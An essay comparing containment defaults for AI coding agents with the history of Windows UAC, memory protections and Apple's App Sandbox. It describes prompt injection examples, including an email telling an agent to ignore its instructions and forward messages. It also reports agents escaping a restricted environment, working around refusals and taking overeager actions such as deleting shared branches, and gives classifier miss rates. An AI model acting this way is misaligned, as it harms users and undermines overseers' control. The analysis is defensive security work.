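# Who should set containment defaults for AI agents: lessons from operating-system security

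## AI agents, the companies that build them, and what a default is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on files, programs and online services as well as write text. A programmer can ask an agent to fix a fault in some software, and it will open the files, edit them, run the tests and report back. It usually runs on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions, so it can open, change or delete anything the programmer can. Somebody has to decide how many of those permissions the agent gets when it is installed, before the user has changed any settings. The companies that make operating systems (Windows, macOS, the many versions of Linux) have made similar decisions about ordinary programs for decades, which leaves a long record to learn from.

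*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models, adds in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that the model decides how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script. This makes agents harder to secure because nobody can list their actions beforehand, but the loop lets other software intervene before a tool call takes effect.

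### The agent loop

In *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a post about the Windows feature of that name, Microsoft gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent has to read and change the site's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also have to read the configuration of the production server, the machine that delivers the live site to the public, to understand how the site gets there. It must not change that configuration, because a mistake could take the site down.

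The mechanics are easiest to follow in Codex, the coding agent of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes them in detail. The program that the developer installs is not the model. It is a harness: the software around the model that carries out the actions the model requests and sends back the results. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates.)

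The harness first puts together a prompt. It starts with general instructions, a list of the available tools and the format for calling each, the current folder, and a message that describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network and when it should ask for permission. The developer's sentence about the website comes last. The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which normally runs on a remote server.

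The model replies with text, which is either a final answer for the developer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". Nothing has happened on the developer's computer yet. The harness reads the request and runs it, refuses it, or stops to ask the developer. If the harness runs it, the operating system starts the command and allows or refuses access to each file the command tries to open, based on the permissions the command runs under. The harness then adds the result, such as a file's contents or an error message, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the developer instead of another tool call. Bolin mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

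In the website example, the model requests access to the code, then requests a page edit and a test run, and all of these succeed. If the new page still fails to appear in a trial run, the model might request the server configuration, find a rule that blocks the page, and request a command that rewrites the rule. Microsoft's post notes that a step like this may make sense as a way to finish the job and yet go beyond what the developer meant to allow. If the developer's account has the right to edit that file and nothing else intervenes, the operating system will allow the command, because its permission check treats the edit as the developer's own.

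A refusal does not necessarily stop the agent either. The model receives it as more text and may look for another way around it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a restricted environment to finish a task.

The same bad request can also come from an outsider. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. On the website job, an attacker might hide text in a code library's documentation that tells the agent to add a line to the server configuration. The loop has no natural defence against this, because the model receives the developer's request and the library's documentation in one conversation. Pirch and colleagues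 examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text this way.

### What each company can see and stop

The loop involves three roles. A model lab trains the model and shapes how it tends to behave. A harness maker builds and ships the harness. An operating-system vendor makes or distributes the system on which the harness and its commands run. They have quite different views of the website job.

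When the model lab also runs the model, it receives the conversation: the request, the tool descriptions, the file contents that the harness sends, and the command that would rewrite the rule. It can train the model not to propose such a command, and it can run a second program that scans the traffic for signs of attack. But the lab can't see the machine, so it has only the text to judge whether a file name belongs to the live server or to a harmless practice copy. Its servers may also be unable to identify which kind of installation sent a request. Anthropic's engineers write that a request from Claude Cowork, their agent for office work, looks the same on the server as a request from any other client. Some Codex customers also choose not to have OpenAI keep their data, so the lab can't review the conversation afterwards.

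The harness has the exact command before it runs, along with the conversation and the developer's settings, so it is the natural place to require approval or block access to a file. But the text of a command doesn't always show what the command will do. A request to run the project's deployment script looks routine, even if the script rewrites the server configuration. The harness's limits also don't cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, for instance, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Bolin says that tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails, and one of those might well be a tool for managing servers.

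The operating system can catch that fortieth line. It handles every request to open a file, start a program or make a network connection, whatever the reasoning behind it, and can refuse any of them. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* lists what this allows in practice, including tags that attribute processes to an agent and filters on file and network access. But the operating system has no information about the purpose of an action. Next week the developer may ask the agent to change the same file, and the two writes will look identical at the operating-system level. If the agent instead edits the configuration over an encrypted connection to the server, the developer's operating system registers a connection to an address, and only the server's system can register the edit.

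What software on a machine can observe differs from what its maker learns. Harness makers and operating-system vendors mostly write their rules in advance and are absent when the command runs, though some information does reach them. Tyler August (2026) reports in *Coding On Windows?* that a hacker, Xusheng Li, found that a recent version of Windows 11 appears to send Microsoft details of which AI agents and programming tools are in use. Microsoft could learn from this that an agent is present without learning what its user asked for.

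One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic train models and also ship harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. Microsoft makes Windows and also has its own agents. One is GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent from its GitHub division. Another is Copilot Code, a coding assistant inside the Windows Copilot app, which reached preview testers in the United States and Canada in December 2026, according to *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available for Insiders* (Giret, 2026).

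The roles can also be split among companies. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out that the Codex harness can work with any model that offers the right interface. A developer could therefore run OpenAI's harness with another lab's model on Microsoft's operating system, and three companies would each handle one part of the website job. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, is a harness that people connect to a model of their choice.

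### Containment, sandboxes and least privilege

Containment means limiting what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic's engineers contrast this with measures applied to the model, such as training and written instructions, which shape only what the agent tends to do. A line in the prompt that says "never edit the production configuration" is therefore not containment, even though it may work nearly every time. Pirch and colleagues likewise observe that only the model enforces the guidance files many agents load at startup, so later text in the conversation can override them.

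A control's location matters as much as what it forbids. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) draw on a year of running Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent with access to customers' live cloud systems. They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, and they distrust prompts and any other control that the agent can inspect or influence. For example, if the rule protecting the server configuration is in a file that the agent may edit, the agent can remove the rule with one tool call.

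The usual means of containment is a sandbox, an environment in which a program can reach only permitted files, networks and processes. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen stresses that the limits on each command must also apply to every program it starts. Otherwise, the deployment script could escape the limits by launching another program.

In operating-system security, the traditional standard for how tight a sandbox should be is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. For the website job, that means only reading and writing the site's code, using the build tools, and reading the server configuration. This is much less than the developer's full authority, which an agent gets if nobody restricts it.

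Pirch and colleagues liken the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls programs' access to the machine. The analogy is useful, but it can make the harness seem more powerful than it is. A real kernel has powers that ordinary programs lack, while a harness on a developer's laptop is often an ordinary program itself. In all four agents the researchers studied, the code that checked access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverted one had a path to the other.

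### Mechanism, initial setting and authority

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has changed it. A containment default is the set of limits that apply to an agent when neither its user nor an administrator has changed the settings.

Defaults differ between products, even those from one company. At launch, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. On the website job, it would have read the server configuration and then asked before changing it. Anthropic's engineers thought this workable because the typical user is a programmer who can judge a command. Claude Cowork is for people who mostly can't, and it shows the agent only the folders the user has selected, so the agent couldn't reach the configuration unless somebody had put it in one of them. Codex by default reads almost anywhere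 and writes only inside the project folder. This gives the right result, letting the agent read the server configuration but not change it, only if the configuration is outside the project folder, and in many projects it is inside.

When people talk about a company "securing" or "containing" agents, they tend to conflate three acts that different parties can perform. The first is building the protection, which means writing the code that can refuse a write to the configuration file. The second is choosing the initial setting, which determines what that code refuses, if anything, on the day of installation. The third is deciding who may change the setting afterwards: the developer, the developer's employer, the harness maker through an update, or nobody.

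Microsoft's arrangement divides these roles among three parties. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) says that an agent's developers define its starting limits, Windows enforces them, and a company's IT staff can require them through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing a fleet of computers. The employer can therefore overrule both the developers and the user. These parts can be released at different times. In October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that the containers were generally available but the Intune policies for managing them were still to come "soon". Anthropic, by contrast, both builds Cowork's protection and sets the default, and it lets business customers' administrators restrict which folders a user may share with the agent.

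The dispute is mainly about the middle act, choosing the limits that apply until someone changes them. The candidates are the model lab, the harness maker and the operating-system vendor. Who should choose is a separate question from who should perform the other two acts, because the party best able to build a barrier may know too little about the work to set it well, and because an initial setting means little if any person or program can undo it unnoticed.

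Evidence about a default has to come from what happened after the protection shipped, because the existence of a protection proves nothing about its default. It is more useful to know how many people still had the protection on a year later, what the others were trying to do when they switched it off, which software stopped working, and who repaired it. Figures on attacks are directly relevant if they also account for displacement, which is when attackers switch to another method after a protection blocks the first. It also matters whether the company that chose the setting stood to gain from a strict or a lax one.

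Even good figures of this kind can fail to show who should set defaults. If attacks fell after an operating-system vendor turned on a protection for everyone, the default probably worked, but a harness maker might have done equally well with the same protection. To compare them, we need cases where different parties set the defaults for similar protections, or where that decision passed from one party to another.

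Lessons from older cases carry over to agents only where they do not depend on someone knowing a program's needs in advance. The developer of an ordinary program generally knows which files it needs and can declare them before release. An agent composes its commands as it goes, so the access that the website job needs on Monday may be wrong for the job on Tuesday.

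## Asking for permission and enforcing a limit

User Account Control (UAC) is the part of Windows that dims the screen and asks whether a program may make changes to the computer. Microsoft introduced it with Windows Vista in 2007 and turned it on by default. It relies on permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before it happens. Microsoft published an unusual amount of data about how people responded to these prompts, and the makers of AI agents have since run into several of the same problems.

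### Why Windows users had administrator rights

An administrator account can change any part of Windows, including the security settings and other people's files, while a standard account can only run programs and change its owner's files. Businesses commonly gave their employees standard accounts. Home users mostly had administrator accounts because Windows 2000 and Windows XP made every new account an administrator unless somebody chose otherwise, as Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?* explains. Johansson's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* put the share of Windows users running with administrative rights at more than 90%.

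Developers wrote software for users who were administrators. According to Russinovich, in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, they assumed that their programs could modify any file or setting on the machine. Many programs saved a user's data in system-wide folders, which worked as long as the user was an administrator. People who tried a standard account found that programs broke, so they had good reason to switch back.

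Windows had the same fault. On XP, a standard user couldn't look at the time zone in the clock's control panel, because Windows didn't distinguish between changing the time zone and changing the system time, which some security protocols depend on. Russinovich mentions companies that left travelling employees as administrators for this reason alone.

A malicious program that a home user started by accident usually had full control of the computer. Individual developers had little incentive to help, because rewriting a program to need fewer rights cost money and almost none of its customers would notice the benefit.

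### Two tokens and a dimmed screen

When someone logs on, Windows creates a token that records the person's account, groups and privileges. It checks this token whenever a program tries to do something. Vista created two tokens for an administrator, one with full rights and a weaker one that programs started with. Windows removed all privileges from the weaker token except five ordinary ones, such as shutting down the computer. It also marked the administrator groups in that token so that membership in them could be used to deny a request but never to grant one.

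A program that needed more privileges had to request elevation, which means running with the full token. Developers normally declared this need in a small file attached to the program. Windows also used rules of thumb, such as treating a program with "setup" or "install" in its name as a likely installer. An administrator could approve the resulting prompt with a click, but a standard user needed an administrator's password, so a parent or technician often had to come and type it.

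The prompt appeared on what Microsoft calls the secure desktop, a separate system screen with a greyed picture of the user's desktop in the background. Ordinary programs can't draw or click on that screen, so malware couldn't approve its own request or cover the real publisher's name with a trusted company's. This made it fairly certain that a person had answered the prompt, though that person might not have understood the question.

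### What Microsoft measured in 2008

The main figures come from *User Account Control*, which Fathi published while running core operating-system development at Microsoft. The number of different programs and tasks that produced a prompt fell 78%, from 775,312 in Vista's first several months to 168,149 by August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, where a session lasts from logon to logoff or for up to 24 hours.

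Both declines have more than one cause. People install software and change settings most when a computer is new, so prompts would have become rarer as Vista machines aged, even if developers had changed nothing. Fathi acknowledges this for the session figure. It probably affects the count of programs too, because Microsoft counted installers separately from the programs they installed, so fewer installations would mean fewer installers on the list. But Vista was also gaining users during this period, which should have pushed the count up. A 78% fall is hard to explain unless developers repaired many programs, but I would not read 78% as the share they repaired.

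Windows itself produced about 40% of all prompts. Its components made up 17 of the 50 most frequent sources in the original Vista and 29 of the 50 after the first service pack, partly because other companies had reduced the prompts from their software faster than Microsoft had.

Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. In one lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi wrote that Microsoft was worried people were responding "out of habit". When the company tested redesigned prompts for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing one, but Fathi doesn't report whether they also made better decisions.

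Internal Microsoft research showed that 88% of Vista users ran with UAC switched on. David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had helped develop the feature, cited the figure in a conference talk reported by McLaughlin (2008) in *Microsoft Exec*. The figure is weak evidence that users liked UAC, since Fathi admits that the off switch was hard to find. Not all of the other 12% chose to turn it off, because Johansson complains that some retailers sold Vista computers with UAC already disabled.

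### A weak check and a heavy hammer

Cross told the conference, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users." Microsoft wanted the prompts to get users to stop running as administrators and developers to stop writing software that required administrator rights, and Cross said this took "a heavy hammer".

The 13% figure is strong evidence against the claim that UAC prompts let users catch harmful actions one at a time, at least in Vista's original design. There is considerably better evidence that the prompts made developers change their software. A program that required administrator rights interrupted its customers every time they opened it, and its developer could end the complaints by removing that requirement. This pressure depended little on whether customers read the prompts. They only had to find them irritating and leave UAC on, which is why the 88% figure matters.

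The weaker token also put pressure on developers. Even administrators now ran most programs with standard rights, so developers could no longer assume their software would have more.

Microsoft kept this pressure on developers, even though people who depended on badly written programs had to keep clicking through prompts. Users had been asking since Vista's test versions for a way to exempt particular programs. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich explains why the company refused. Developers might stop fixing their code, and a program's installer, run once with administrator rights, could add the program to the list of exemptions even if only administrators could edit that list.

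### The quieter default in Windows 7

Microsoft made an exception for itself in Windows 7, released in 2009. By default, programs from other companies still caused prompts, but most changes to Windows settings did not. This default was the second-strictest of four settings, which ranged from a prompt for every system change to no prompts at all. In Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the product team explains that it chose this default with customers who used a single administrator account in mind.

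Through auto-elevation, Windows gave certain programs full rights without asking the user. A program qualified if it was marked for auto-elevation, carried the digital signature used for Windows code, and was in a folder that standard users couldn't modify. Microsoft excluded the command prompt because other developers could have used it to run whatever they liked with administrator rights.

One reasonable argument for the change was that it would reduce approval fatigue, the decline in attention as permission prompts accumulate. Microsoft had found that people got much less from the information in a prompt as the number of prompts rose, and cutting routine prompts is an obvious remedy. The change also made sense if the prompts were mainly meant to pressure other companies to fix their software. Russinovich says that prompts for Microsoft's own components did nothing to encourage Microsoft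 to fix them, since it already had its own reasons to do so.

But the exempt programs gave attackers a way in. A malicious program with ordinary rights could change a setting that an exempt Windows tool read at startup, and the tool would then launch the attacker's program with full rights and no prompt. OSNews, a technology site, asked at the time whether it was wise to sacrifice security for usability. Years later, Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, pointed to a public collection of 81 ways to bypass UAC, some of which still worked on the latest version of Windows 11. Users could always restore Vista's stricter behaviour with a slider, but Project Zero notes that few people change the default.

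### What Microsoft promises to repair

A security boundary is a limit that the vendor commits to enforcing and to repairing when it fails. In its published criteria for Windows security updates, Microsoft describes a boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust. The boundaries it lists include the separation between users, the isolation of virtual machines, and a Windows sandbox called AppContainer. Microsoft intends to fix a vulnerability in any of these with a security update if it is serious enough.

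Microsoft puts UAC on a different list, of "defense in depth" features, which make an attack harder but are not guaranteed to stop it. Microsoft says it does not intend to issue security updates for ways around these features, though it may fix some in a later version of Windows.

Russinovich writes that Microsoft initially wanted Vista to have an impermeable barrier between ordinary and elevated programs, but dropped that goal because of usability and compatibility. Both tokens belonged to the same user, who had one set of files and settings and expected those settings to apply in elevated programs too. Malware could tamper with the settings and wait for an elevated program to use them. It could also replace an unsigned installer just before the user approved it, and the prompt would look the same.

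Microsoft's public message was less clear than this. Johansson points out that the company's security guide for Vista presented UAC as a main defence against malware. Project Zero and Russinovich also differ on the timing. Project Zero describes Microsoft downgrading UAC from a boundary once the design's weakness became apparent. Both agree that Microsoft has not treated UAC as a boundary since.

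A more basic limitation for AI agents is that UAC was meant to protect the system from the user's programs, not to protect the user's own files. Johansson and Russinovich both warn that malware with standard rights can still steal or delete everything the user has. An agent can do the same, so it could wipe a folder of family photographs or rewrite the server configuration in the website project without triggering a UAC prompt.

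### Administrator Protection

Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes the company's newer attempt at the same problem, a Windows 11 feature of the same name. The user signs in with limited rights. When a program needs more, the user confirms through Windows Hello, which accepts a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Windows then runs the program under a hidden administrator account with its own files and settings, and destroys the token when the program closes. The feature removes the shared settings that undermined UAC and, apart from a few special cases, auto-elevation.

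In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, spoofy (2025), a member of Microsoft's security team, called Administrator Protection a "strong security boundary" and expected it to become the default eventually. The team tested 79 known ways around UAC, and Administrator Protection fully or partly blocked all but one. In May 2025, Microsoft told developers that the feature was a new security boundary.

The rollout of Administrator Protection has had problems. Project Zero's researcher found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently in test versions, and Microsoft fixed them all. The feature reached an optional update in October 2025, but by 1 December Microsoft had disabled it because of a compatibility problem. In June 2026, STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) listed another bypass, with an official fix.

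When the rollout resumed in August, Microsoft's release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), stated that Administrator Protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary" and is off by default. It was still off by default a month later, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026). The August notes don't explain why Microsoft reclassified the feature. The June fix shows that Microsoft was repairing bypasses before August, but not whether it will feel obliged to repair the next one.

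Forum users replying to Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* reported that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel now asked for administrator rights. A few said the update had turned Administrator Protection on without their consent, contrary to Microsoft's stated default. These are a few anecdotes, but they resemble the complaints about Vista. Nearly two decades after UAC appeared, Microsoft has yet to make its stronger replacement the default.

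### Permission prompts in Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code asked users by default before doing anything riskier than reading a file, an approach much like Vista's. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that users approved about 93% of prompts, a slightly higher share than Vista's home users had.

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, which lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network unless the user allows it. The agent can act freely within those limits, so the number of prompts fell by 84%. Microsoft's similar figure of 78% is the fall in the number of programs that caused prompts, and much of that fall came from other companies' work on their own software, whereas Anthropic changed its own harness.

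The second remedy, auto mode, hands approvals to another model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one component scans the files, web pages and command results that reach the agent, and adds a warning if they look like a prompt injection. A separate classifier judges the riskier actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

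The classifier works in two passes. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it tried to delete the copies on the shared server.

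| Stage | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second pass cut mistaken blocks to about a twentieth of their previous number but let through more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic judged this a good trade-off, much as Microsoft had accepted a weaker check in Windows 7 to reduce interruptions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were let through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier in these tests ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the rates may not hold for later models.

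Auto mode also lets edits to files in the project folder skip the classifier, because the user can review and reverse them later. If the website's server configuration is in that folder, the agent can rewrite it without any check, although the default rules should block a command that puts the change into production. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection to use inside a sandbox, and advises against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems.

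### What a 93% approval rate shows

Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so these approval rates alone don't show that people weren't paying attention. A programmer who has asked an agent to fix a bug, for example, will want it to edit the file and run the tests.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, plus 60 harmless ones because the user wants the job done differently. A careless user refuses 70 at random, which on average catches fewer than one dangerous request. Both users approve 93% of requests, so the overall approval rate doesn't show how often each approves a dangerous one.

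Other evidence is mixed. Microsoft's lab study is the best support for inattention, since people who can't say why a prompt appeared have hardly evaluated it, even if they were right to approve it. But approvals in Vista rose from 89% to 91% while prompts were becoming rarer. If fatigue were the whole explanation, fewer prompts should have made people more careful and, if anything, less likely to approve. This is only a hint, because the mix of requests was also changing and the habit of approving may outlast the fatigue that caused it.

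Anthropic's data on experienced users is similarly ambiguous. These users let Claude Code proceed without individual approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They may now be watching the overall direction of the work instead of reading each request. This kind of attention is less useful when a single command can do the damage before anyone interrupts.

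The most direct test would be for the harness to occasionally ask volunteers to approve a clearly harmful command, with the command disconnected so that approving it did nothing, and record how many people refused. Varying the number of ordinary prompts beforehand would show whether volume causes people to approve harmful commands. Existing logs could also show whether people respond differently to the same kind of request early and late in a session. Anthropic could run its classifier on requests that people have already answered, and see whether they refused the flagged ones more often than the rest.

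This matters for the choice between human approval and auto mode. The classifier misses roughly 17% of overeager actions, but there is no matching figure here for people, and one can't be derived from the 93%. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement over skipping all permissions and arguably a step backwards from approving each action with care. Most users are probably somewhere in between, and whether auto mode would be an improvement for them depends on how many overeager actions they miss themselves.

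### Whether agent prompts put pressure on developers

UAC's prompts influenced developers because each one named a program, and that program's developer could make the prompt disappear by requesting fewer privileges. Responsibility for an agent's request is harder to assign. If Claude Code asks for network access to install a code library, the cause might be the model's choice of method, the harness's rules, the library's installer or the user's instructions. The library's developer may never hear about the prompt, and the user is more likely to blame Claude Code.

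The pressure therefore falls mainly on the harness maker. It clearly affected Anthropic, which built both the sandbox and auto mode in response to approval fatigue. But a harness maker can also remove prompts by letting the agent do more without asking, which an outside developer facing UAC could not do. The sandbox replaced many prompts with an enforced limit, while auto mode replaced them with another model's judgment, which is weaker protection. Both make users happier, so user complaints alone won't push a company towards the safer option.

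Claude Code users can also approve whole categories of command in advance, or switch off every prompt with a single option. Anthropic found that many had created very broad rules for convenience, including some that let the agent run any code. Auto mode suspends the rules of this kind that it recognises. Microsoft refused to offer UAC's users a list of exemptions because it would have reduced the pressure on developers to change programs that triggered prompts.

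Permission prompts could still change how software gets written if the companies behind agents used them as evidence. A model lab could train its models to prefer methods that need less access, and a harness maker could publish the names of the tools that most often require exceptions. The equivalent of Microsoft's count of 775,312 would be the number of distinct tools and packages that lead agents to ask for access beyond the sandbox. Tracking that number over a year or two, while the sandbox's rules stay the same, would help show whether software is changing.

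## Optional, on-by-default and compulsory protections

UAC was still on for 88% of Vista users, partly because the off switch was hard to find. If Microsoft had shipped it switched off, with an on switch that was just as hard to find, far fewer people would probably have had it. How many people have a protection therefore depends heavily on what they have to do to turn it on or off.

### Four strengths of protection

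An override is a supported way to switch a protection off or make an exception to it. Protections come in four strengths, depending on whether they are on by default and how hard they are to override.

| Strength | Who must act for the protection to fail |
|---|---|
| Available on request | Nobody. It stays off until someone turns it on. |
| On unless switched off | A user, developer or administrator who changes one setting |
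| On with a difficult override | Someone willing to go through several steps, or to find an administrator's password |
| Compulsory | The vendor, by changing its rules, or an attacker who finds a flaw. Users have no switch, though they can move to another product. |

The same protection can be optional for some people and compulsory for others. An employer can make a sandbox compulsory for its staff even though the harness maker lets other users switch it off. A developer may also decide whether to use a protection on behalf of customers who never learn that there was a choice.

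An AI agent may itself override a protection, so an override counts as difficult only if the agent can't access it.

### Two memory protections in Windows

Many attacks exploit a programming error that lets an outsider write more data into a program's memory than there is room for. In the classic version, the extra data contains the attacker's instructions and overwrites an address, so that the program jumps to those instructions and runs them. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) blocks the last step by preventing the processor from running instructions in writable memory. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. The two work best together, because an attacker who can't run new instructions may still jump to useful ones already in the program.

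Microsoft introduced DEP for Windows XP in 2004 and ASLR with Vista in 2007. Cevik (2012), in *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications*, lists four system-wide modes for DEP: opt-in, which covers only programs set to use it; opt-out, which covers every program not exempted; always on; and always off. Microsoft chose opt-in for personal computers and opt-out for servers, because some programs generate code in data areas as they run and DEP would stop them. ASLR also depended on a flag the developer set when building the program.

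So on a home computer the developer decided whether these protections applied, while the customer bore the risk. Three surveys from the following years show what developers chose.

In 2010, when DEP was nearly six years old, the Danish security company Secunia examined 16 popular programs and found that half used neither protection (Prince, 2010, *Third-Party Windows Apps Not Using Microsoft Security Features, Researchers Find*). *Top Apps Largely Forgo Windows Security Protections* (Krebs on Security, 2010) lists the eight, which include Java, QuickTime and OpenOffice.

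In March 2011, a Microsoft survey of 41 popular programs found that 71% fully supported DEP, although the sample included some of Microsoft's own software, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks*. Only 34% fully supported ASLR, while 46% supported it partly and 20% not at all. Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP* reports that Microsoft called ASLR adoption "very slow" in most categories. Every browser in the sample fully supported ASLR, but only 30% of browser plug-ins did.

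In 2012, Cevik examined every file in 45 widely used third-party programs. About 65% of the files that users could run directly had DEP, and 76% of all the files he checked for ASLR had it. But only nine programs had DEP in all of their files, and only four had ASLR in all of them. Full coverage matters for ASLR because a skilled attacker can get around it if the program loads even one file at a predictable address.

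These surveys found that many popular programs lacked some or all of the protections years after Microsoft had built them. The results don't form a trend, because each survey used a different sample and Cevik's count was much stricter. For example, he included browser toolbars and other extras that came with the installers.

Vendors seem to have left out DEP and ASLR mostly through neglect and confusion. Secunia's report, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR* (2010), describes support as "usually trivial to implement" but says that an extra step for Windows XP confused almost all vendors. Firefox set its DEP flag in June 2008 but didn't take the extra step until July 2009. When Krebs contacted the makers of the eight unprotected programs, one said its newest version already had both protections, two promised to add them, and none defended leaving them out. Bad publicity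 seems to have prompted at least some companies to act, but it depends on someone checking whether programs use the protections.

Cevik's data also suggests that the default settings in developers' tools affected which protections programs had. Microsoft's development software, Visual Studio, had applied two older memory protections automatically since 2003, and Cevik found them in 93% and 91% of the files he tested for them. A newer protection that developers had to enable themselves was in only two of the 45 programs. Age explains part of that gap, because the newer protection dated only from 2008. But DEP was about as old as the two automatic protections and still reached only 65%. The percentages cover different sets of files, so the comparison is rough.

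A default in a development tool reaches only software built with a recent version of that tool. Cevik found 113 files built with a version of Visual Studio from the 1990s, and none had the protection that later versions applied automatically. Of the 45 programs, 34 included files from more than one vendor. A harness maker has a similar problem when users connect tools that other companies wrote.

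Microsoft eventually made Windows turn DEP on automatically for 64-bit programs. Developers had to build these programs afresh anyway, so there were few old ones to break.

### Apple's App Sandbox, in and out of the store

Apple's App Sandbox allows a better comparison, because the same protection is compulsory for programs in the Mac App Store and optional for Mac programs distributed elsewhere. A sandboxed program gets a private folder and can't read the user's other files, go online or use the microphone unless its developer declares a need, called an entitlement. Apple documents about 50 entitlements. One gives the program access to any file the user picks in an ordinary "Open" window, so choosing the file also grants permission.

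Apple first planned to require the sandbox for everything in its Mac App Store from November 2011, then postponed this to March 2012, as MacRumors' *Apple's Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Gaining Renewed Scrutiny as Deadline Approaches* (2012) reported. The requirement took effect on 1 June 2012. It was still in force in April 2026, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026). Developers who sell their programs elsewhere have never had to comply.

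In *State of the Sandbox* (2019), Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues downloaded every free program they could find in the Mac App Store, and thousands more from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They launched each program and used macOS to check whether it was running in the sandbox. In *R+R*, Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study about five years later and added open-source programs.

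| Source of the programs | Sandboxed, 2019 study | Sandboxed, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store (compulsory) | 93.5% of 8,366 | 99.1% of 4,314 |
| MacUpdate (optional) | 10.9% of 4,672 | 26.1% of 564 |
| Open-source programs (optional) | not studied | 17.8% of 1,757 |

Nearly all the unsandboxed programs in the store in 2019 predated the sandboxing requirement, and Apple seemed to tolerate updates to them. A handful ran without the sandbox because of a bug that made macOS skip it when a program's entitlements file began with a certain invisible marker. Apple fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

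The gap between the channels could arise because different kinds of program end up in each. Blochberger and colleagues could partly check this, because 173 programs appeared in both. Of these, 53 used the sandbox in both versions, 26 in neither, and 94 only in the version from the store. So of the 147 programs that developers had sandboxed for the store, nearly two thirds ran without the sandbox where Apple did not require it. This is the best evidence in the two studies that the requirement itself changed what developers did. It is not quite a controlled experiment, since some of the MacUpdate versions may have been out of date or had extra features that the sandbox would have blocked.

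The rise on MacUpdate from 10.9% to 26.1% is less convincing. Pastukhova and colleagues suggest that the store's rule may have influenced developers elsewhere. But they got usable results for only 564 of 2,239 MacUpdate programs, so the two samples may not be comparable.

Both studies also undercount protection outside the store, because they counted only programs that use Apple's standard sandbox. *Sandboxing on macOS* points out that many large programs sold elsewhere use custom sandbox rules.

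The App Sandbox was optional, but by 2019 Apple's development tool, Xcode, turned it on by default for new projects, so developers had to switch it off if they didn't want it. Many programs on MacUpdate were old and may have predated this default, so the 10.9% figure doesn't show whether the default failed. It doesn't distinguish developers who rejected the sandbox from those who hadn't started a new project after the change.

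Uptake can be even lower when nobody pushes developers to adopt a protection. Alhindi and Hallett (2024) examined all the software packages of four open-source operating systems and found that fewer than 1% directly used any of five sandboxing mechanisms. Many more used one indirectly, through other software that did.

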